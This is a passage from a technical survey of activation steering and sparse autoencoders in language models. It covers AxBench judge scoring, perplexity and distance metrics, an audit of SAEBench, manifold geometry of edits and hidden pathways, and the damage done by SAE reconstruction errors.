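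$$\text{FD} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The Fréchet distance depends only on the mean and covariance of each set. A round Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the ring is therefore at distance zero from it, even though many of the cloud's points lie in the empty middle. For this reason, Luo and colleagues also plotted their activations along the two main PCA components, which can reveal differences in shape that the distance doesn't measure.

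The earth mover's distance does respond to shape. For two sets of $N$ activations, it is the average distance between partners when each natural activation $h_i$ has one edited partner and the pairing $\pi$ makes the total as small as possible:

$$\text{EMD} = \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_i-\hat{h}_{\pi(i)}\rVert$$

Finding the best pairing takes a lot of computation, so Grant and colleagues use an approximation. They note that the result did not always match how far the sets appeared to have diverged in their plots. The plots showed only two dimensions, so the mismatch could have come from the plots rather than the approximation.

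Both distances are above zero even between two finite samples of natural activations, so a raw value is hard to interpret without a baseline. Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 training activations with held-out activations and got a Fréchet distance of 0.22 for Llama 1B and 2.60 for Llama 8B, so a distance of 2 would be poor for the 1B model but below the sampling error for the 8B model.

The baseline also has to contain the natural activations that the edit is supposed to imitate, as it does in Grant and colleagues' work. Successful steering makes the concept more common, so a comparison with general text would count some of that success as deviation. Even with the right baseline, both distances ignore which activation belongs to which token, so shuffling natural activations among the tokens of a text would leave both at zero while ruining the model's output.

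### Rating steered text

*AxBench* measures control by having another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, rate the steered text. For each concept, the steered model answers ten ordinary instructions at 14 steering strengths. The judge gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept ($c$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

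$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero. Five of the instructions are used to choose the best strength, and the reported score comes from the other five.

In one example of this scoring rule, Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model with an alcohol feature and asked it how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave this 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 2 for instruction, so the overall score was $3/(0.5+1+0.5)=1.5$. In another example, they used a China feature, and the model answered a question about visiting Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave this 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for instruction, so the overall score was zero, whereas an ordinary average would have been 1.

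*AxBench* rates concept, instruction and fluency separately because, when a single prompt combined them, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the response followed the instruction. Without the fluency rating, a model could score well by producing relevant fragments that make no sense together. The instruction rating concerns only the topic, so a wrong answer can still get full marks.

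The rule allows only five overall scores for a response: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. An average below 1 means some responses scored zero. For example, *AxBench* reports an average of 0.165 for its main SAE method, so at least 83% of those responses must have received a zero on at least one rating. Small differences between low averages mostly reflect how often each method avoids a zero.

A single score also doesn't show how a method behaves at other steering strengths, so researchers vary the strength and plot the average concept rating against the average fluency rating. The best combinations form the concept–fluency frontier, along which raising one rating lowers the other. A method is better if its frontier lies further out, meaning it gets a higher concept rating at the same fluency rating.

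These averages can also mislead. Suppose half the responses are full of the concept but unreadable, and the other half are fluent but don't mention it. Concept and fluency would both average 1, which looks like a reasonable compromise even though every response failed. *AxBench* avoids this by taking the harmonic mean of each response's scores before averaging across responses.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures fluency without a judge. The unsteered model reads the steered text $y_1,\ldots,y_T$, written in response to a prompt $q$, and the measure is how surprising it finds each token on average:

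$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_{\text{unsteered}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)\right)$$

Lower perplexity means more predictable text, but predictable text is not always fluent. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) points out that repetitive text can have low perplexity, while well-written text in a complex style can have high perplexity. After a model has repeated a phrase several times, the next repetition is easy to predict.

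Successful steering can also raise perplexity, because an unsteered model assigns low probability to an answer about budgeting that turns to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reduces this problem by instructing the unsteered model, in its system prompt, to show the desired trait. It also scores the unsteered model's own response to the same prompt as a baseline. A baseline is needed even without this problem. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) describes perplexity as a relative measure when a model scores its own text, so its average of 2.48 with ordinary steering is informative only when compared with its average of 2.27 without steering.

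Some papers use the same word for a different test, in which the steered model predicts ordinary text instead of generating its own. This measures how much steering damages the model's predictions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used Wikipedia text, on which the unsteered model had a perplexity of 4.81. Subtracting a deception-related vector at strength 1 raised the perplexity to 7.28 when the vector came from the prompt's last token, and to 48.17 when it came from the response's tokens. Random vectors left it near 4.81.

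### How far to trust the judge

Model judges make mistakes, and the harmonic mean can magnify them. Jørgensen and Hansen found several responses that got a concept rating of 0 even though they contained the concept or something close to it. In one, a model steered with a feature labelled "training" drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth. In another, a model steered towards Spain wrote its code comment in Spanish.

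In those two cases the overall score would still have been 0, because another rating was also 0. With a "cavalry" feature, however, a single rating decided the overall score. When asked to clarify "The chicken is ready to eat", the model began with a horse that was ready to eat. The judge gave 1 for fluency, 1 for instruction and 0 for concept. Whether a horse counts as cavalry is debatable, but a concept rating of 1 would have raised the overall score from 0 to 1.

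In a small trial by Jørgensen and Hansen, Danish bachelor students tended to be more generous than the GPT-4o-mini judge on some of the ratings. The trial found no clear evidence that the judge's ratings were biased towards some steering methods. A uniformly strict judge would lower every method's scores without changing their order, but the trial was too small to rule out a bias that does change the order. Choosing steering strengths on one half of the instructions and testing on the other would not remove such a bias, because the same judge rates both halves.

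*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a more careful human study, with 296 responses from five methods. Raters judge fluency from the response alone, then see the instruction, and finally the concept, so they have the same information as the *AxBench* judge at each step. The study leaves out concepts such as punctuation marks because successful steering toward them looks the same as broken text, so neither human nor model judges could rate them reliably.

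### An audit of SAE benchmarks

Researchers often compare SAEs with SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its metrics and found that two should not be used. Both involve setting features to zero, so they might seem especially relevant to steering:

- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a probe on data in which two attributes always occur together, such as profession and gender. It then removes the features most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.
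- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the features that matter most to a probe for one class, such as one profession, and checks whether probes for the other classes are less affected.

Chanin checked whether SCR and TPP scores improved as an SAE trained. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell during training. Chanin also constructed a perfect SAE for artificial activations built from known features. With the standard setting of ten removed features, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, and TPP scores barely correlated with how well the SAEs' decoder directions matched the true features.

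Repeating a test on the same SAE with different random seeds showed how much two SAEs' scores must differ for the difference to be meaningful. For single runs, Chanin puts this threshold at about 3.9 times the standard deviation between seeds. TPP with 50 features averaged only 0.094, yet two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 to be distinguishable. The threshold was 0.008 for the most reliable metric, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets. Even that metric struggled to separate similar SAEs, and none separated them as clearly as squared error, though a stable metric can still measure the wrong thing.

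In another check, Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions, so that each feature kept its encoder but got another feature's direction. Steering with such an SAE would add the wrong concept almost every time.

| Metric | What it tests | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features can classify texts | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Sparse probing, larger version | The same, on more datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 |
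| Automated interpretation | Whether a feature's label predicts when it is active | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | Whether an edit to one attribute leaves others alone | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 features | Removal of an unwanted attribute | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 features | Selective damage to one class | 0.046 | 0.004 |

The probing and labelling scores did not change because those tests use only the encoder, so a high score on them is no evidence that an SAE's directions are good for steering. Shuffling the decoder did change the SCR and TPP scores, but these metrics failed the other checks. RAVEL's disentanglement score changed strongly with shuffling and varied little between seeds, which makes it the most promising of the six for this purpose. But Chanin could not test it against known features, because it requires a real language model, whose true features nobody knows.

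## Theory: when an edit leaves the natural region

Papers on steering use "manifold" for three things: the region where natural activations are common, a smooth curve or surface fitted through those activations, and the set of outputs that the model naturally produces. An edit can leave one and stay within another.

### Three meanings of "manifold"

Let $p(h)$ be the probability density of natural activations at one layer. The high-probability region is the set of activations where $p(h)$ is above some threshold. Grant and colleagues use the widest version of this region, the support, which contains every activation the inputs can produce. They call an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the support of the edit's target class.

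*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* draws no boundary. It defines the length of a path so that travel through sparsely populated regions is expensive:

$$L = \int \frac{\lVert dh\rVert}{\sqrt{\alpha\,e^{-E(h)}+\beta}}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, and the energy $E(h)$ is low in regions where natural activations are common. Under this definition, the shortest path between two activations bends to stay in those regions.

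Estimating a density in thousands of dimensions is hard, so the experiments in that paper use a fitted curve instead. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer and passed a smooth curve through the averages. For weekdays, the curve is interpolated between seven averages. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* explicitly does not claim that a true smooth manifold exists, because each task has a few hundred facts with about 21 paraphrases each.

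The behaviour manifold consists of output distributions. To build it for weekdays, the researchers took the model's probabilities for the seven days, plus one category for all other tokens, and fitted a curve through the average distribution for each answer. They measured the distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ with the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\lVert\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\rVert$$

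Distances along the activation curve correlated closely with distances along the behaviour curve (0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months). Straight-line distances between the same activations correlated less closely (0.89 and 0.53). However, the activations came from layer 28 of 32, which is so near the output that the two curves could hardly be very different.

There is good evidence that the fitted weekday curve passes through regions where natural activations are rare. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) took thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. The preceding text shifted all seven activations together. After they subtracted this shared shift, the activations formed seven clusters with a typical scatter of 0.23 ring radii, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart.

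Gupta and colleagues then looked for prompts that might fill the gaps between days. Mentioning a time of day moved an activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved activations towards the centre of the ring but kept them aligned with one day or the other. An activation halfway between Monday and Tuesday on the curve is therefore on the manifold in the geometric sense, but probably not in the probabilistic sense. Weekdays are discrete, though, and a continuous concept such as colour may well fill its curve.

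### Why straight edits leave a curve

If natural activations lie on a curve, a straight edit will usually leave it. On a circle of radius $r$, the midpoint between two points separated by an angle $\theta$ is $r\cos(\theta/2)$ from the centre. For points 120 degrees apart, this is half the radius. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a ring, it is 0.90 of the radius for neighbouring days and 0.22 for days three apart.

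Going all the way from one point to the other does end on the circle, but only from the right starting point. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be three points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that $a+b+c=0$. The vector $v=b-a$ takes $a$ exactly to $b$. Adding the same vector to $c$ gives

$$c + b - a = -2a,$$

which is twice as far from the centre as any natural point. Adding it to $b$, which already has the desired value, gives a point 2.65 radii out. Dense steering adds one vector to every token, so a strength that is right for some tokens can be far too large for others.

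Small edits do little harm by this measure. A step of length $s$ along the tangent ends $\sqrt{r^2+s^2}-r$ outside the circle. When $s$ is small, this distance is about $s^2/2r$, so it grows with the square of the steering strength, and faster on a more tightly curved manifold. On a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 ends 0.005 outside, and a step of 1 ends 0.41 outside. Raval and colleagues saw this pattern on artificial manifolds with adjustable curvature, where linear steering degraded as they raised the curvature and the strength, and failed badly once their curvature setting passed about 8.

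### Leaving a region without curves or holes

A region doesn't have to be thin or curved for an edit to leave it. Grant and colleagues proved this for activation patching, which replaces part of one activation with the corresponding part of another. Suppose the natural activations of a class fill a disk with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Take two of them, $c+(r,0)$ and $c+(0,r)$. Keeping the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other gives

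$$\hat{h} = c + (r, r), \qquad \lVert\hat{h}-c\rVert = \sqrt{2}\,r.$$

Each coordinate has a value that occurs naturally, but the combination lies about 41% further from the centre than any natural activation.

They prove in general that swapping coordinates is always safe only if the region is a product of its coordinate ranges, meaning that every value of one coordinate can occur with every combination of the others. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes have this property. A ball does not, and an edited point can land further outside it when the coordinates come from many natural points. In a ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions, each coordinate can reach $r$ on its own, but the point with all coordinates at $r$ is $r\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, which is 64 radii when $d = 4{,}096$.

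The theorem guarantees only that some swaps leave the region, and most swaps between typical points might stay inside. It covers swaps rather than added vectors, but it applies to feature steering if the coordinates are an SAE's feature values, because clamping a feature to a value it had on another text swaps one coordinate. To keep every text inside the region, that value would have to be compatible with every natural combination of the other features. Features for Monday and Thursday are unlikely to meet this condition, since a single mention of a day rarely activates both.

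If the region of natural activations is bounded, adding the same nonzero vector to every activation in it must push some of them out, whatever the region's shape. Otherwise the vector could be added repeatedly without any activation ever leaving, which is impossible in a bounded region. An edit that applies only to activations without the concept can avoid this if the activations with the concept form a region of the same shape, shifted by that vector.

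### Departures that later layers ignore

Leaving the natural region may have no effect on the output. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a weight matrix $W$, then any change $\delta$ with $W\delta=0$ disappears:

$$W(h+\delta) = Wh$$

The null space of a matrix $W$ contains the changes to an activation $x$ that leave $Wx$ the same. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to any later computation $\psi$ and any set $X$ of activations. Their behavioural null space contains every vector $v$ for which $\psi(x+v)=\psi(x)$ at all $x$ in $X$. They call departures from the natural region in these directions harmless.

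An edit that leaves the natural region can also be harmless if later layers use only coarse information about a coordinate. Suppose the natural activations are $(1,1)$ and $(5,5)$, and later layers use the exact value of the first coordinate but only the sign of the second. Replacing the second coordinate of $(5,5)$ with that of $(1,1)$ gives $(5,1)$, which never occurs naturally, but the output is the same as for $(5,5)$ because the second coordinate is still positive.

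In a transformer, the null space of a weight matrix gives less protection than this suggests, because the model rescales the activation before multiplying it by the matrix. If an edit adds a vector that is perpendicular to the activation and has the same length, the rescaling shrinks the original activation by a factor of about 1.4, even if $W$ ignores the added vector. It is safer to test an edit by running all the later layers. Grant and colleagues propose isolating the part of an edit that points away from nearby natural activations, adding that part to other natural activations, and checking whether the output changes.

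### Departures that open hidden pathways

Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it makes the model produce the expected output through a pathway that natural activations never use. They constructed a small network in which a difference-of-means edit does this. The network takes an activation $(h_1,h_2,h_3,h_4)$ and computes three units, each set to zero if negative:

$$\begin{aligned}
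u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)\\
u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(h_2-0.5)\\
u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The network outputs class A if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two natural activations. The average for A is $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$ and the average for B is $(0,0,1,0.5)$, so the steering vector from B to A is $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$.

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
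|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: $(1,0,1,0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: $(0,1,1,0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: $(0,0,1,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: $(0,0,1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after steering: $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after steering: $(0.5,0.5,1,0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A. The first works only through $u_3$, which is zero on every natural activation. The second works through $u_1$, which natural A activations also use. A researcher who looked only at the answers would conclude that the steering vector captures how the network recognises A, which would be wrong for the first edit.

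Distance does not distinguish the two edits, because both edited activations are 0.87 from the nearest natural activation and 0.5 from the nearest weighted average of the natural A activations. That average is $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$ in both cases.

Grant and colleagues point out that moving the edited activation to this point cancels the change of answer, and they take this to confirm that the effect came from leaving the natural region. But the same move also cancels the second edit, which used no hidden pathway. This happens because the point is an equal mix of the two natural A activations, where all three units are zero, so the network does not classify it as A. Pulling an edit back towards an average of natural activations can therefore destroy a legitimate effect.

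A hidden pathway undermines a claim about how the model normally works, but it may not matter to someone who only wants a particular output. The risk for that user is that the pathway has other effects in other contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, to their example, along with a context value that counts towards it. On the first natural B activation, the answer becomes C only when the context value exceeds 1.25. After the steering edit, the threshold falls to 0.75. The edit appears to work in any context below 0.75, so a test with too few contexts would miss the problem. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change.

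### Can distance reveal a hidden pathway?

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this in four real language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They added artificial pathways that are inactive on all the test prompts but that some edits activate. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them. The edits included patches and difference-of-means vectors at various strengths. The tasks were choosing between "he" and "she" and making a verb agree with its subject.

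Each measure of distance was scored by how often it gave a larger distance to a success that depended on an artificial pathway than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the deviation from the local tangent space both scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so successes through an artificial pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on either task.

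A test using later layers did better. Liu and Chen reran each edit while holding the neurons in those layers to the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway had pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. In the three larger models, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

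These pathways were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how common natural ones are. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of edit on the verb task. But that edit came from a method trained to change the verb without using the directions along which activations naturally vary most, which almost forces it to use unusual pathways. The result therefore gives more reason for caution about optimised steering vectors than about averages such as DiffMean.

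### What a sparse autoencoder can represent of a curve

The arguments so far apply to both dense and feature steering. Whether SAE features reduce or worsen the off-manifold problem depends on how an SAE represents a curved concept. Bhalla and colleagues studied this representation in theory and in experiments.

They start from a model of activations called an additive mixture of manifolds. Each concept $i$ has its own manifold $\mathcal{M}_i$, and an activation is the sum of one point from each of the few concepts present:

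$$x = \sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i\in\mathcal{M}_i$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present, and $f_i$ maps a point on the manifold into activation space. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the model to reason exactly and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

An SAE has to rebuild this sum from a few decoder directions, each scaled by a non-negative value. To represent a curve, it needs enough directions to span the flat space that contains the curve. A circle needs two directions because it lies in a plane, even though a single angle specifies a position on it, and a sphere needs three.

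Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if one small group of features reconstructs every point on it. If the manifold lies in a flat space of $k$ dimensions, the group $S^*$ may contain at most $k$ features, and for some small error $\varepsilon$ it must satisfy

$$\left\lVert x-\sum_{i\in S^*}z_i(x)\,d_i\right\rVert\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x \text{ on the manifold.}$$

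Their subspace recovery theorem guarantees capture under these conditions:

- Exactly $k$ of the SAE's decoder directions span the flat space that contains the manifold.
- No two decoder directions in the whole SAE are too similar. The cosine of the angle between any two must be smaller in size than $1/(2k-1)$, which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a sphere.
- The SAE reconstructs points on the manifold with an error of at most $\lambda$.

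The group of $k$ features then reconstructs the manifold with an error of at most a constant times $\lambda$. This guarantee assumes that the SAE has already learned the right $k$ directions, so it doesn't imply that training will find them.

The theorem also applies to an idealised encoder, because its proof replaces the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a step-by-step search that can give features negative values. This avoids a conflict that arises when values must be non-negative. Two features with non-negative values can reach only the wedge between their directions. They can rebuild a circle inside that wedge, but a circle centred on the point where both values are zero requires at least three directions. Among any three directions in a plane, at least two have a cosine of 0.5 or more in absolute value, which exceeds the limit of 1/3.

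### Tiling and dilution

An SAE can also represent a manifold by tiling it, with different features active on different parts. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, the parts hardly overlap, so moving along the manifold switches one feature off and the next one on. In dilution, several features are active at each point, and the active group changes gradually. The parts overlap a lot, but no small group of features covers the whole manifold. Both forms can have low reconstruction error, so the fidelity measures described earlier don't distinguish them from capture.

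Training can favour tiling because tiling allows fewer features to be active at once. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of features divided the circle into ever smaller arcs. In a simulation where one common manifold absorbed features like this, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct concepts. But when the points from the circle also varied in their distance from the centre, tiling stopped and extra features soon stopped helping. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is closer to real activations.

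Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations in 128 dimensions to see which regime occurs when the true manifolds are known. Each activation was the sum of points from four of 48 manifolds, which included circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They then trained SAEs with 512 features, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. For each manifold, they kept only as many features as its flat space has dimensions and measured how much of the manifold's variation those features explained.

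Capture was best at an intermediate L0, the number of active features. When very few features were active, unrelated manifolds had to share them, and when many were active, redundant features fired at each point, which is dilution. The paper places the peak near four active features. This is surprisingly low, because each manifold needs two or three directions on average, so capturing four manifolds at once should take about ten active features. In a separate analysis in the same paper, which groups features by how they activate together, the groups were clearest at about 8 to 16 active features, which fits the theory better.

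The real SAEs fell into the dilution regime. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 features, and tested them on concepts such as colours, temperatures, ages, days and years. Explained variance rose as they allowed more features per concept, and levelled off only when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions the concept occupies. Individual features covered local parts of a concept, with different features responding most strongly to different days of the week, for example. For years, some features were active every ten years, matching the last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

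The decoder directions also differed between SAEs, although the overall layout of each concept was similar across them. Steering with "the Monday feature" may therefore produce a different edit with each SAE.

### What happens when one tile moves

Bhalla and colleagues infer from tiling that pushing a single feature moves the activation off the manifold, which would explain why such steering is often ineffective or brittle. A simple test case is a shattered circle of radius 1 with seven days evenly spaced around it. Each day has one feature, whose decoder direction points from the centre to that day. Each feature reconstructs its day exactly when its value is 1.

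If Monday is active and steering raises its feature from 1 to 3, the activation moves straight outwards to three radii from the centre. If steering instead sets Thursday's feature to 1 and leaves Monday's at 1, the activation lands 0.45 radii from the centre, pointing halfway between the two days. It reaches Thursday only if steering also switches Monday off.

Setting Thursday's feature to 10 instead brings the activation within 3 degrees of Thursday's direction, but puts it about nine radii from the centre. A large value can outweigh the feature that is already active, but it also moves the activation far off the circle. This may partly explain why Templeton and colleagues needed such extreme feature values.

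The inference therefore holds in this idealised case, but tiling isn't the cause. Suppose an SAE captured the circle perfectly, with one feature for the horizontal coordinate and one for the vertical. Changing only the horizontal feature moves the activation along a horizontal line, which meets the circle at no more than one other point. Grant and colleagues' theorem applies here too, because a circle isn't a box and so its coordinates can't vary independently. Better SAEs would make it easier to find the features that have to change together, but single-feature edits would still leave the circle.

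It is also unclear how much leaving the curve matters. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to weekday activations at layer 2 affected layer 28. The effect was weakest around the seven days, and these insensitive zones extended outwards and inwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier work had found low sensitivity around natural activations. If the same holds here, a moderate push outwards from Monday would leave the fitted ring but stay in a region where the later layers respond much as they do to ordinary Mondays, so the edit would be weak rather than destructive. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate that an activation is natural, and nobody has checked whether the decoder directions of weekday features point along these spokes.

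Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in small steps between the average activations for neighbouring values of a concept, such as successive temperatures, and found that the model's word probabilities changed smoothly. This is evidence that the geometry affects behaviour, but they never changed an SAE feature. Capture is proved for an idealised encoder and dilution is observed in real SAEs, while the claim about steering with single features remains an inference. A direct test would clamp one feature of a tiled concept, measure how far the activation moves from natural ones, and compare that distance with the one produced by changing all the concept's features together.

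Another response is to build the groups into the SAE. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) replaces single decoder directions with blocks of directions that switch on together. One block can then hold a whole manifold, with the values inside the block giving the position on it. In principle, a user could steer by moving to another natural position within the block. However, *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that even if a block has enough room for a concept, training may not put the whole concept there.

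## Direct measurement: do reconstructed activations look natural?

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction is an edit, even when nobody changes a feature. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee found that this edit disturbs a model's predictions far more than random changes of the same size. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the experiment and traced much of the gap to how the random changes were chosen.

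### Equal distances, unequal damage

Gurnee used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations, and ran it on two million tokens of text. At one layer at a time, Gurnee replaced each activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. For comparison, Gurnee replaced $x$ with a random point at the same distance:

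$$\lVert x_{\text{rand}}-x\rVert = \lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert$$

Depending on the layer, the reconstructions raised KL divergence and loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did.

The reconstructions damaged the model's predictions because they pointed in the wrong direction, not because shrinkage made them too short. When Gurnee gave each original activation the length of its reconstruction but kept the original direction, the predictions hardly changed. Stretching each reconstruction to the original length made the KL divergence slightly higher. Layer normalisation probably explains why length mattered so little.

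When Gurnee edited only one token, the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage at that token as a random change. The gap therefore can't be due only to SAE errors at different tokens resembling each other and adding up while random changes tend to cancel. The gap varied a lot, with many reconstructions about as damaging as a typical random point and many others much worse. SAEs for attention layer outputs did better than those for the residual stream, with 0.9 to 1.7 times the KL divergence of random changes.

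### Why random directions are an easy comparison

A uniformly random direction spreads a change evenly over every dimension of activation space. Natural activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and training probably does little to make later layers respond to the directions that hardly vary. Much of a random change may therefore have little effect on later layers.

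Gurnee raised this possibility with the example of a 1,000-dimensional space in which the model uses only 500 dimensions. On average, half of a random change's squared length falls in those 500. An SAE error might fall entirely within them, because the SAE learned its directions from natural activations. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so the SAE error would raise KL divergence twice as much as a random change of the same length. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 4.5 would require the model to use about 22% of its dimensions, or roughly 170 of the 768 in GPT-2 small. Real sensitivity presumably fades gradually instead of stopping at a boundary, but the calculation shows that an SAE could produce ratios like Gurnee's without an unusual defect.

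A fairer baseline matches the natural spread of activations. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) drew random activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They moved an original activation towards one of these random activations, or towards a real activation from another text. They did not test SAE reconstructions.

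Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in this design. Moving a fraction $t$ of the way from $x$ to another activation $x'$ gives

$$x + t(x'-x) = (1-t)x + tx',$$

so the edit removes part of the original activation as well as adding something new. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, two real activations are 81.59 apart on average. A change of length 20 towards another activation therefore removes about a quarter of the original, along with what it encodes about the text. SAE errors don't necessarily do this, so the comparison is unfair in the other direction: it makes the baseline too damaging.

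They solved this by taking the difference between two other activations and adding it to the original. In the table, $x$ is the original activation, $a$ is a real activation from elsewhere and $r$ is a random activation with matched mean and covariance.

| Baseline | Direction of change | Matches natural spread | Subtracts the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Uniformly random | No | No |
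| Covariance-matched difference | $r-x$ | Yes | Yes |
| Real difference | $a-x$ | Yes | Yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | $r_1-r_2$ | Yes | No |
| Real mixture | $a_1-a_2$ | Yes | No |

If activations are sums of feature directions, the difference between two real activations is also a combination of feature directions, some with negative coefficients, and any constant part cancels. The mixtures therefore change the activation along directions that the model uses, without deliberately erasing what was there.

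Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap with isotropic random changes. When they used either mixture instead, the baseline's KL divergence came much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6, reconstructions and covariance-matched mixtures had nearly the same KL divergence across SAEs with different L0. At other layers, according to Lee's longer write-up, the reconstructions were sometimes more damaging than the mixtures and sometimes less. The two mixtures had similar effects, which suggests that the overall spread of activations matters more here than any finer structure.

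Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise these replies by saying that Gurnee's effect disappears. That summary is too strong, given the differences between layers and because Heimersheim and Mendel never inserted a reconstruction. Heimersheim also lost some confidence in their finding that GPT-2 is more sensitive to changes towards real activations than towards random ones, because subtracting the original activation may largely explain it.

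The new baseline removes most of the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size, but it doesn't show that reconstructions are natural. The baseline adds the difference between two unrelated activations to a third, which may itself produce an activation the model never reaches. KL divergence also doesn't measure naturalness, since even a natural activation from another sentence could change the predictions completely.

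### Reconstructions that preserve predictions from unusual places

Conversely, a reconstruction can preserve the model's predictions while lying far from the original activation. End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation itself, and they usually have a low KL divergence despite a large squared error.

Lee and Heimersheim studied these SAEs by moving activations different distances along the direction of the reconstruction error. For ordinary SAEs, the KL divergence rose much as it did for covariance-matched mixtures. For end-to-end SAEs, it stayed low up to a distance of about 50 and then rose steeply. The later layers were apparently insensitive to the directions of these errors, at least over that range.

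Lee suspects that end-to-end SAEs keep KL divergence low by using space outside the region of typical activations. Lee supports this by noting that the feature directions of end-to-end SAEs are spread more evenly over activation space than those of ordinary SAEs. If Lee is right, training an SAE only to preserve predictions could make its reconstructions less natural. It is less clear whether this applies to a variant also trained to preserve activations in later layers.

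Lee and Heimersheim also added single decoder directions to activations, using features that were inactive in the text. On average, these directions changed the predictions more than isotropic random ones did. Whether they had more effect than the mixtures depended on the type of SAE and its L0, with directions from sparser SAEs having larger effects. Lee suggests a reason unrelated to feature quality, which is that directions from sparser SAEs may align better with the main axes along which activations vary. Two feature directions added at the same length can therefore differ in their effect on the output.

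### Plateaus around real activations

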